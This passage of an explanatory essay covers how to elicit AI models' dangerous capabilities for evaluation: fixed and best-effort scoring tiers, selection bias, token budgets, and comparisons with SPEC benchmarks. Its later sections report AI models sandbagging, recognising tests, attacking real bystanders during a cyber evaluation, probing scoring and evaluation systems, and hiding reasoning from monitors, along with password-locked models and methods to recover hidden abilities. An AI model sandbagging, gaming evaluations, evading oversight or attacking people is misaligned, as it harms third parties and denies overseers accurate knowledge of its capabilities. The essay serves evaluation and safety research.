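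| Safeguards | Off; models available only with safeguards on go in a separate table |
| Refusals | Count as failures, with the number reported beside the score |
| Scoring | Automatic check for a secret string |
| Broken runs | Rerun once if the server log shows a fault, then score zero |
| Exceptions | Chat template, tool-call format and output limit, if the model meets all five conditions |
| Models used in development | Four models from four developers, named in the report |
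| Review | After 12 months, or sooner if a model scores above 90 per cent or more than 20 per cent of its runs hit the token limit |

Each model would need 60 × 2 × 5 = 600 runs and could use up to 6 billion tokens. To reduce this, an evaluator could cut the number of attempts from five to three, for a total of 360 runs, and use only three wordings of each prompt. Dropping the second scaffold would save more, but readers then couldn't tell whether the ranking depended on the first.

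## Running the best-effort tier

CyberFixed, the example protocol above, gives every model the same scaffolds and token limit. For a best-effort score, evaluators instead adapt the setup to the model. They need rules about how hard to try and which tasks to practise on, because otherwise the score depends on their patience and luck.

The procedure has six steps:

1. State whose effort the evaluators are imitating.
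2. Fix a budget and a rule for when to stop.
3. Tune the setup on development tasks.
4. Freeze the setup.
5. Run it once on held-out tasks.
6. Read the failures and repair only the kinds that the plan allows.

### Whose effort, and how much of it

AISI points out that attackers differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. Evaluators have to choose which kind of attacker to imitate, because that choice determines what they may change.

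| Person imitated | What the evaluators may change |
|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Prompts and any setting the product offers |
| Skilled attacker | Also the scaffold, the tools, the number of attempts and methods of getting past safeguards |
| Thief with the weights | Also the model itself, through further training |

METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models work on their own, gives reasons not to test a model exactly as it comes. One is that anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can retrain it. Another is that users of a popular model will try many approaches, and some will find better ones than the evaluators did.

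The budget has to cover work done before an attack as well as during it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes adaptation-time compute, which an attacker might use beforehand to retrain the model or improve its scaffold, from deployment-time compute, which the attacker uses on the target itself. Evaluators should set a limit for each, and another for their own working hours.

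The computing cost can be modest. In AISI's hacking tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 a run, trying ten setups three times on each of CyberFixed's 20 development tasks would take 600 runs and cost $6,000. Five attempts at each of the 60 scored tasks would take another 300 runs and cost $3,000.

A single token limit would be wasteful for short tasks and too low for long ones. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. Evaluators can therefore set each task's limit by estimating how long a skilled person would need, although the relationship varies a lot between tasks.

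The number of attempts should depend on the target. An attacker who has a copy of a program can try again as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. If *c* of *n* recorded runs succeeded, the chance that at least one of *k* runs picked from them is a success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 12 runs. Its success rate is 25 per cent for one attempt and 1 − 126/792, or 84 per cent, for five. The 84 per cent is relevant to the copied program and the 25 per cent to the login page.

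### Dividing the tasks

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the tasks used for the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score.

Those percentages suit a large collection of tasks better than a small one. CyberFixed has 80 tasks, so the final set would have only 16 to 24. If a model's true success rate is 40 per cent and it tries each of 20 tasks once, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance error) is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20), or 11 percentage points. With 60 tasks, it is 6 points. The Network presents its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks usually matters more.

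Keeping 60 tasks for the final score leaves only 20 for tuning, which makes it hard to tell a good setup from a lucky one. Wei and colleagues chose a split in between, with 54 tasks for development and 36 for testing, and balanced the two sets by difficulty. When a capability threshold is at stake, it seems better to favour the final set, because evaluators can partly make up for a small development set by reading transcripts closely but have no way to make up for an imprecise final score.

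Both tiers should use the same scored tasks so that readers can compare the results. The tuning team must not see these tasks, but transcripts from the fixed-protocol runs could reveal them. To prevent this, the evaluators can finish tuning before they run the fixed protocol, or keep its transcripts away from the tuning team.

AISI's checklist for elicitation experiments tells researchers to choose a baseline and a type of analysis and to run a small pilot study. They then look for glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. The checklist also covers leakage. AISI's researchers report changes that didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat them.

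The Network similarly wants evaluators to record every setting they tried, what they discarded and why they chose the final version. It also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve their experiments and a draft report before they start work on the model. Because they write the plan that early, they can't adjust it to produce a convenient score.

### Why the best development score is too high

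Suppose the evaluators try ten setups on the same 50 tasks and report the best score, but tuning has achieved nothing and every setup has a true success rate of 40 per cent. Each score has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 6.9 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will average about 40 + 1.54 × 6.9 ≈ 51 per cent.

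The error grows with the number of setups:

| Equally good setups tried | Average score of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 56% |

The calculation assumes that the setups' scores are independent. In practice the setups share a model and a set of tasks, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between scores were 0.5, the bias with ten setups would be multiplied by √0.5, falling from 10.7 points to 7.5. That could still move a model across a threshold.

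SPEC can tolerate flag mining, the search for the best compiler flags on the benchmarks themselves, because its measurements vary so little. In the Cisco result from 2018, programs compiled with the same flags for base and peak differed by at most about 1 per cent between the two. If chance variation were 1 per cent for each of ten programs, it would be about 0.3 per cent for their geometric mean, and the best of ten equally good sets of flags would look only about 0.5 per cent faster. Flags that raise the score by 5 per cent therefore do make those programs faster, though they may do little for a buyer's software. By contrast, a prompt that scores 10 points higher than others on 50 hacking tasks may be no better than they are.

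Held-out tasks remove this bias because the winning setup's luck in development doesn't carry over to new tasks. The setup that scored 51 per cent in development will score 40 per cent on average on 50 fresh tasks. A single result can still be wrong by 7 points or more, but it is about as likely to be too low as too high. This works only if the evaluators run one frozen setup. If they ran three equally good finalists on the held-out tasks and reported the best score, they would bring back nearly 6 points of bias.

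Evaluators should remove the bias, even though a score that is too high is the safer error in a test for dangerous abilities. The size of the bias depends on how many setups they tried, so a model could look more dangerous only because its testers had more time. A developer could also fairly dismiss a biased result. Evaluators who want a margin of safety should add it openly to an unbiased score.

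### Why best effort can score below the fixed protocol

SPEC's testers can publish a base result as their peak result, so they never have to report a peak score below base. AI evaluators can include the fixed protocol among the setups they try in development, but they may still have to report a best-effort score below the fixed-protocol score.

Evaluators may pick the wrong setup. Suppose the fixed protocol has a true success rate of 45 per cent and a tuned setup has 40 per cent. Each attempts 20 development tasks once, with independent results, and evaluators pick the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. They will pick the tuned setup about 37 per cent of the time, and it will then probably do worse than the fixed protocol would have on the held-out tasks.

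The tuned setup can score lower than the fixed protocol by chance even when it is better. If its true success rate is 45 per cent and the fixed protocol's is 40, it will score lower on 60 held-out tasks about a quarter of the time. More attempts per task would make this less likely.

The evaluators should publish the lower best-effort score anyway. If they replaced it with the fixed score whenever that was higher, they would again be choosing between setups by their scores on the reported tasks. With two equally good setups and 50 tasks, this would add about 4 points to the published score on average.

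### Which failures to repair

In 2024, METR published an early set of guidelines for the whole procedure. It wanted a score that represents what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work, without requiring evaluators to do all of that work. Under the guidelines, evaluators first give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best available scaffold. They then sort the remaining failures into three types and treat each differently.

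| Type | Example | During development | On held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to the model's underlying ability | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or the scaffold cuts off the instructions | Fix all of them | Repair all of them |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix them | Leave them |
| Trade-off: easy to fix for one task, but the fix may harm others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix the main ones, or decide to repair them case by case | Repair them only if the evaluators chose the case-by-case approach |

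An attentive person with no special knowledge of the task should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure. The failure should also recur in the same direction. A line in the prompt may fix a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are, but if the model sometimes overestimates the difficulty and sometimes underestimates it, the problem is probably real.

METR allows three kinds of repair on held-out tasks. Evaluators can fix the problem and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the model continue from there, or count the run as a success. These can give quite different scores. Suppose a model solves 24 of 60 tasks and refuses 6 others. It scores 40 per cent without repairs and 50 per cent if the refusals count as successes. If the evaluators fix the refusals and rerun those 6 tasks, and the model solves 3 of them, it scores 45 per cent. Rerunning is the best option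 because it tests whether the model had the ability. Evaluators should also keep the unrepaired score, since every repair involves some judgement.

METR is more cautious about suspicious successes, because a developer could lower its model's score by explaining them away. It recommends altering and rerunning such a task only if the task has a clear bug or a new human trial shows that it is much easier than before. If the overall score falls noticeably after evaluators exclude or redo runs, METR treats the drop as evidence of gaming.

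The evaluators stop tuning when they have dealt with all the spurious failures and every major type of non-spurious failure. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the five most important. This rule suits a small development set, where the score is too noisy to show whether one more change helped.

METR treats a development score well above the held-out score as a possible sign of overfitting, where the setup fits the practice tasks too closely. But in the selection calculation, choosing the best of ten equally good setups can produce a gap of around 10 points even if tuning has done no harm. METR suggests also testing a less closely fitted version, which can help distinguish overfitting from this selection effect.

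A third party can then read the held-out transcripts and confirm that each remaining failure has an explanation and that the rules allowed the evaluators to leave it unfixed. METR also suggests testing the whole procedure on a well-known older model to see whether the score is reasonable.

Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and don't expect another team to improve it significantly. The declaration covers only approaches that people already know will help, because METR accepts that a team that tried 100 strategies might find one that worked within a week. Ideally, another team would later test the declaration by trying to beat the score.

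METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The weakest part is probably the distinction between spurious and real failures, because two careful evaluators could disagree about whether a model that gives up early could have made more progress.

### What METR does now

METR's current tests follow the same outline with fewer rules. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff first study a new model on a small development set, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Software and keyword searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review those runs. The staff also check whether the model had enough tokens.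 The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Searching for a better scaffold doesn't always raise the score. METR (2026) compared its own general scaffolds with two commercial coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple scaffold in only 50.7 per cent of the samples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's more complex scaffold in only 14.5 per cent.

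The METR researcher first looked for tasks on which the commercial tools did much worse, and found that the grading software had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. If the researcher hadn't checked the failures, this fault would have counted against the tools. The researcher also raised the limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the preliminary result.

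A setup can also become less effective when the software around it changes. METR (2026) moved its tests to a new platform in January and reran five models on the old tasks. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the old platform. For o3, the time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate was 94 minutes on the old platform and 78 on the new one. METR thinks these two models probably performed slightly better with the old scaffold. A frozen setup should therefore include the exact version of all its software.

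METR's latest tests will probably be harder to tune for. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. In one of them, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Evaluators can try far fewer setups when experts have to grade each answer than when software checks for a hidden string.

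Evaluators can also do more if developers give them better access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside four companies, METR had access to the companies' best internal models and the models' raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This reasoning can help an evaluator see whether a model misunderstood a task or gave up.

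### How much elicitation has gained

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute a model would need to perform as well without the technique. For example, Toolformer, a small model that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20.

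| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Training to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
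| Agent scaffold | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' experiments and had little confidence in any single one. The gains were also often narrow. A calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic but little else. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so a modern baseline already includes them. The more durable finding is that additional training typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, so many more people can afford to improve a model than to build one. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer, with protections starting before a model reaches the dangerous level.

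In 2025, Wei and colleagues showed how cheap this could be in cybersecurity. They used an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and a budget of eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. They tried five ways of spending it:

- making repeated attempts;
- allowing more steps per attempt;
- having the model revise its own prompts;
- training it on its own successful solutions;
- having it redesign the workflow of its scaffold.

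The model had no help from people or stronger models. On a set of hacking exercises written for secondary-school students, its performance rose by more than 40 per cent relative to the baseline. A gain of that size would raise a success rate of 50 per cent to more than 70 per cent. Wei and colleagues also listed seven earlier evaluations, including tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes. Some had varied the number of attempts or steps, but none had tried the other three methods.

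More recent cyber results come mainly from larger token budgets. AISI estimates that, for the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the 80 per cent time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models make better use of additional tokens, so a best-effort budget that was generous for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

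In software engineering, by contrast, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit on SWE-bench Pro from about 16 million tokens, the top of its usual range, to 30 million improved average performance by only 0.3 points. The usual limit was already high, so most of the benefit from extra tokens had come below it.

They also let models submit several answers to each task, which helped on all five benchmarks they tested this way. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, a task counted as solved if any submission was correct. Further submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Evaluators should allow this feedback only if the person they are imitating would have it. An attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked, while a novice who asks for a laboratory procedure may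 be unable to tell which of three answers is right.

### When to stop adding tokens

AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether a model still solves new tasks as the budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues use a numerical test of the same kind. They measure how much the score rises over the last doubling of the budget and convert this to a rate per tenfold increase:

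(score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

They count a rate below 1 percentage point as a plateau. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the score must rise by less than 0.3 points over the last doubling to qualify. This is strict for a small evaluation. With 60 tasks and five attempts at each, one successful run adds 0.33 points, so a single late success rules out a plateau. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving too fast at 50 million tokens to count as having plateaued.

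Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on these tests, proposes watching the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. In an invented example with 100 runs at each limit, the figures might be:

| Limit per run | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $500 | 10 | $50 |
| Medium | $1,000 | 25 | $40 |
| High | $2,000 | 35 | $57 |

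The medium limit gives the cheapest successes, so it suits an evaluator who has little money or is imitating a criminal who can pick among many targets. It is a poor choice for imitating a government that wants to break into one particular network. Such an attacker would gladly pay $57 instead of $40 to use the high limit, where the model succeeds 35 per cent of the time.

Evaluators will often run out of money before the score plateaus. They then can't honestly sign METR's declaration without a qualification, because they know a larger budget would probably raise the score. They should state the token limit in the declaration and describe the score as a lower bound.

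## Where elicitation differs from setting a compiler flag

SPEC can let vendors search freely for the best compiler flags because a flag should change only how fast a program runs. SPEC's software compares each program's output with the expected output, usually within a tolerance that depends on the program. It checks the short untimed runs as well as the timed ones. A flag that speeds up a program but makes its output wrong therefore earns no score.

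### Changing what the model does

SPEC checks that the answer is right before it scores the speed. Evaluators of AI models have no such separate check, because in a test of hacking ability the score is the share of right answers. A change in elicitation that goes too far therefore shows up only as a higher score. For example, if an evaluator pasted the solution into the prompt, the model would find the secret string and the grading software would record a success.

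For many elicitation methods, though, the comparison with setting compiler flags for a peak score works well. A larger token budget or a better way of keeping the model's earlier reasoning doesn't change the model or add knowledge of the task. The same model works under better conditions, much as the same source code runs faster with a better compiler. These methods can change the model's output, but SPEC doesn't require identical output either, since it lets compilers reorder sums in ways that change the rounding.

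The comparison with a compiler flag holds up less well for methods that give the model information. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way to distinguish drawing out a capability from supplying it. Under its definition, a model has a capability if it performs the task well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary is not. A lot of useful help in hacking falls between the two. A reminder to read the error messages is like the translator prompt, while a list of 200 known weaknesses in web servers is more like the dictionary.

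Further training is harder to classify because it changes the model's weights. If the score then rises, the training may have brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. The amount of training can help show which. A model that goes from 10 to 60 per cent after training on one worked solution must have had most of the ability already, because a single example is too little to teach hacking. After 10,000 worked solutions, the same rise would be much harder to interpret.

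Evaluators can also give the same help to an older, weaker model. If a hint sheet raises the older model's score from 5 to 50 per cent and the new model's from 10 to 52, the hint sheet supplies most of the ability.

Because of this difference, the best-effort score describes a model together with everything the evaluators added to it. The score is still useful, but whether an addition belongs in it depends on whom the evaluators are imitating. Training on 10,000 solutions belongs in a score that represents someone who stole the weights, but not in one that represents an ordinary user, who couldn't do that training. Evaluators should therefore follow an extra rule and list any training or information about the tasks that they added. This rule matters less for the fixed-protocol score because every model gets the same help.

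### A search that never ends

A compiler's manual lists its flags, but no manual lists every way to elicit an ability from a model. Someone can always write another prompt, build another tool or combine two old methods. A best-effort score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and another team might get a higher score.

A defender of the analogy could reply that SPEC's peak scores are lower bounds too. A compiler with 100 on-off flags has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible combinations, too many for any vendor to try. New compilers also raise old machines' scores, as ServeTheHome's test of LLVM showed. SPEC calls a published result a declaration that others can obtain the same performance, and doesn't require the vendor to promise that nobody can do better.

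The reply is correct, but the people who read the scores need different things from them. A buyer wants to know that a server will do at least this much, which is what a lower bound provides. Someone deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards wants to know that it can do no more than this. Call the model's ability *a*, its best-effort score *s* and the capability threshold *T*. Apart from chance errors and successes gained by cheating,

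*a* ≥ *s*

If *s* is at or above *T*, then *a* must be too, so a best-effort score can show that a model is dangerous. If *s* is below *T*, *a* could be on either side, so a low score can't show that the model is safe. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise point out that it is hard to prove a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that nobody has found yet might bring it out.

Evaluators can get closer to an upper bound if they have more access to the model than the attacker does. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) cites an argument from earlier research that editing a model's weights or internal activity gives a more cautious estimate than prompting alone. An attacker who can only type prompts will probably do no better than evaluators who can also retrain the model. But Greenblatt and colleagues note that retraining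 doesn't reveal what a model would gain from tools or a scaffold, so evaluators have to work on those as well. Evaluators have no access advantage over an attacker who has stolen the weights.

SPEC's rule for correcting results also needs to be reversed for dangerous-capability evaluations, so that understated scores are corrected. Under SPEC's rule, a vendor that tested a pre-release machine must correct its result if the finished product is noticeably slower, but not if it is faster, because an understated score doesn't lead a buyer to pay too much. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should date each best-effort score and retest models still in use when a new method raises other models' scores by a lot.

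### Methods that no company sells

SPEC requires official results to use supported products that customers can get, and it bans "prototype", "experimental" and "research" methods. Without these rules, buyers might never get the performance they read about.

Attackers can use tools that have no customer support. They can write a private scaffold, try a research method on the day it appears, or wait for a better one. For example, Le and colleagues have released the code for their method of editing a model's internal activity. A rule copied from SPEC might exclude it because it isn't a supported product, but a skilled thief could use it.

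SPEC's rule is still good for the fixed protocol. Open-source scaffolds and documented settings let other people repeat the test and keep developers from submitting special versions that no customer will see. The rule also suits a best-effort test that imitates an ordinary user, who has only the settings the product offers. Under SPEC's rules, testers can also publish results from experimental methods as estimates.

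When evaluators imitate a skilled attacker or a thief, they should allow any method that person could plausibly obtain, even if it isn't safe for general use. SPEC keeps assertion flags out of base because they could make a customer's program crash, but a thief who retrains a model for hacking won't care if it gets worse at French. Evaluators should still document their methods, as SPEC requires, at least for reviewers, even where the details are too dangerous to publish.

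No test can include methods that don't exist yet. How much this matters depends on how long attackers will have the model. A company can withdraw a model from its own service, but it can't recall published or stolen weights.

Evaluators could estimate a margin for future methods by running last year's models with this year's methods. Suppose the old models gain 8 percentage points, and a new model has a best-effort score of 48 per cent against a threshold of 60. At the same pace, the new model would reach 56 per cent after one year and 64 per cent after two. A company that plans to retire the model within a year could argue that its score will stay below the threshold, but a company that publishes the weights could not. This forecast is crude, since one good idea could bring several years' gains at once, but it is better than assuming that attackers will stop improving.

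### When the subject can recognise the test

The most serious difference is that an AI model, unlike a processor, may well detect that it is being tested. Software has long responded to tests without understanding them, though, as the Fortran compiler that searched for "DONGARRA" did. Greenblatt and colleagues compare developers who might hide a model's abilities with Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions.

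SPEC also has a rule for computers that adapt to a program as it runs, for example by rearranging its instructions. SPEC imagines an extreme case in which the computer recognises both the program and its input, skips the work and prints the answer. It therefore allows a system to adapt during a run but not to carry over information that identifies a particular program, such as its filename, size or checksum.

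Such a ban works because SPEC can name the clues. A language model might infer that it is being tested from the wording of the task, or from a company network where nobody sends any email. Evaluators can remove some of these clues, but they can't list them all. Recognising a dangerous-capability evaluation might also lower a model's score, whereas computer vendors have used recognition to raise theirs.

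Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. A developer could train a model to sandbag. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, add that a developer could cause hidden underperformance by accident. For instance, training that discourages a model from openly refusing dangerous tasks might lead it to attempt them badly instead. A model might also sandbag for reasons of its own. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, cite experiments in which models sandbagged in artificial situations without being explicitly told to.

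A second score gives no protection if the model holds back on both. A model that could score 50 per cent under the fixed protocol and 65 per cent with best effort might instead score 20 and 22 per cent. Readers could take the small gap as a sign that the evaluators had found nearly all of the model's capability. Intel's compiler caused the reverse problem by raising base and peak scores together.

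### Why suspicion is not proof of underperformance

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* presented evidence from pre-release tests of models. In 96 per cent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

The 96 per cent figure doesn't measure whether the model performed worse. A model can consider that it might be in a test and then dismiss the idea, or believe that it is in a test and try its best anyway. Students usually know when they are sitting an exam, and most try harder because of it.

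*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model acted despite believing it was in a test. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation, and it often attacked them anyway. Someone who saw only that reasoning might have expected a half-hearted attempt.

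A model may also try to raise its score. METR found in August 2026 that AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had tried to learn how the scoring worked. When AISI mistakenly set up a hacking task that nobody could solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of a test affects what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company used tools that read a model's internal activity and had a judge model score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test appeared to influence a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic didn't report whether awareness made the model behave better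 or worse, or by how much. An evaluator needs to know both to correct a capability score.

Running the same tasks with and without signs of a test shows directly whether a model does worse when it appears to be under evaluation. Le and colleagues trained a small model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. It got 85 per cent of the questions right without such a hint and 4 per cent with one, so this comparison would have exposed the behaviour immediately.

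Real models are harder to check because evaluators may not be able to remove every hint. They could compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but there may be too few runs without a mention. If a model mentioned a test in 96 per cent of 300 hacking runs, only 12 would remain. With a success rate near 50 per cent, the standard error for those 12 would be about 14 percentage points. A model that scored the same with and without deliberate hints might also have recognised both versions as tests.

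Evaluators can also look for signs of sandbagging in the model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems without writing down any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Newer models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when AISI instructs them to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The report doesn't cover how often models do this without being instructed to.

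Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Its stated limitations include the possibility that Anthropic underestimates how strong those capabilities are and how common awareness of evaluations is.

### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

Evaluators can't rule out sandbagging by watching a model, so researchers have tested whether they can recover an ability that a model doesn't show. Natural cases are hard to study because nobody knows what the model can actually do. Researchers therefore measure a model's ability, hide it, and see which methods bring it back.

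In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. A coding model with 7 billion parameters, for example, learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password, on tasks that included coding, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

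For tasks with long answers, training on one correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on solutions from a weaker model recovered only part of it, no matter how many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training rewards the good ones, recovered most of it if the model had reasonably good examples to start from.

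*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods on models that were harder to unlock. Some were locked with a password, and others had also gone through circuit-breaking, which is training that disrupts the model's internal activity. According to Le and colleagues' summary, prompting and further training could recover hidden abilities, but activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, could not. On coding tasks, only further training worked, so Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

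Taylor and colleagues describe a contest in detecting sandbagging that researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran later in 2025. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. A blue team had to identify those two without knowing how the red team had trained the models. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one task, and the password couldn't contain any help with the task. The red team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

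In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and study the models' internal activity, but it classified only one of the five models correctly. It then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 correct solutions. It found the sandbagger it had missed but classified only two of the five models correctly. Tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average.

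Training on a single correct solution from the same evaluation restored both sandbaggers to full performance. But some of the honest models improved as well, so a rise in the score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

That is a much smaller problem for a best-effort score than for detection. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do don't have to decide why it did badly before. If showing the model one worked solution raises its score from 20 to 60 per cent, the 60 is the better estimate of its ability, whether it was sandbagging or had misunderstood the answer format.

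Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on solutions to one kind of problem could unlock performance on other kinds, even those locked with a different password. In the contest, however, training models on tasks where they weren't sandbagging failed to restore their performance on tasks where they were. Evaluators are therefore safer using solutions to development tasks that closely resemble the held-out ones.

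### Editing the model's internal activity

In August 2026, Le and colleagues overturned part of the verdict against activation steering. Earlier attempts had added a push in some direction. Le and colleagues instead measured the model's position along that direction when it answered honestly, and then set it to that value. If *h* is the model's internal activity, *v* is the direction (a vector of length 1) and *t* is the honest value, the new activity is

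*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *tv*

The middle term removes the current value and the last term puts in the honest one. In one small model, the value was −28 when the ability was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. The ability came back at a value of about 31, roughly 61 per cent of the way between the two (−28 + 0.61 × 96). Setting the value to +68 crossed that threshold, but setting it to zero did not and recovered only 26 per cent of the lost performance.

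Across eleven password-locked models, the method recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap between locked and honest scores on multiple-choice questions, about as much as further training did. It also recovered 99 per cent of the gap in the model trained to fail when it detected signs of an evaluation. Results were mixed on coding tasks, and the method failed on circuit-broken models. An evaluator who relied on the older form of steering in 2025 would have missed abilities that the newer form could recover a year later.

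In November, Niyigaba and colleagues reported another method. They told four models either to answer questions correctly or to get them wrong, then looked for attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between different places in a text, whose activity was less closely linked to that of related heads when the model was told to get the answers wrong. In all four models, switching off a small share of these heads recovered more of the lost performance, on average, than switching off random ones, though the amount recovered varied from model to model. It lowered scores by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were told to answer correctly.

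Both methods need examples of the same model behaving honestly. The researchers had such examples because they had hidden the abilities themselves. An evaluator who suspects a new model of sandbagging has no password and may not know which of its answers are honest.

### A training check for best-effort scores

The two-tier scheme still works if models sandbag, but it needs an extra rule. Where evaluators can train the model, they should train a copy on a few correct solutions to development tasks and run it on the held-out tasks. They should do this even when imitating an ordinary user, who couldn't train the model, because a sandbagging model might perform badly for evaluators and then well for the user, who isn't testing it. For an ordinary user, they should report the result beside the best-effort score as a check, since the training might also have taught the model something new.

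Evaluators can use password-locked models to test their own procedure, as Greenblatt and colleagues propose. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent with its password and 10 per cent without it. If a team that doesn't know the password reaches 55 per cent, it has recovered (55 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 90 per cent, of the hidden ability. A team that recovers only 30 per cent of that ability shouldn't put much trust in a low score from a new model. Success is less conclusive. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked ability may be easier to recover than one a model hides for its own reasons.

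The rule is weakest for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write the correct solutions. Evaluators would have to rely on reinforcement learning, and a model might resist that too. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies models that strategically change what they try during this training. If a model never tries an attack that would succeed, training has nothing to reward. The model's score would stay low in both tiers, and the evaluators couldn't tell whether it lacked the ability or had avoided using it.

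## Reporting and checking the two scores

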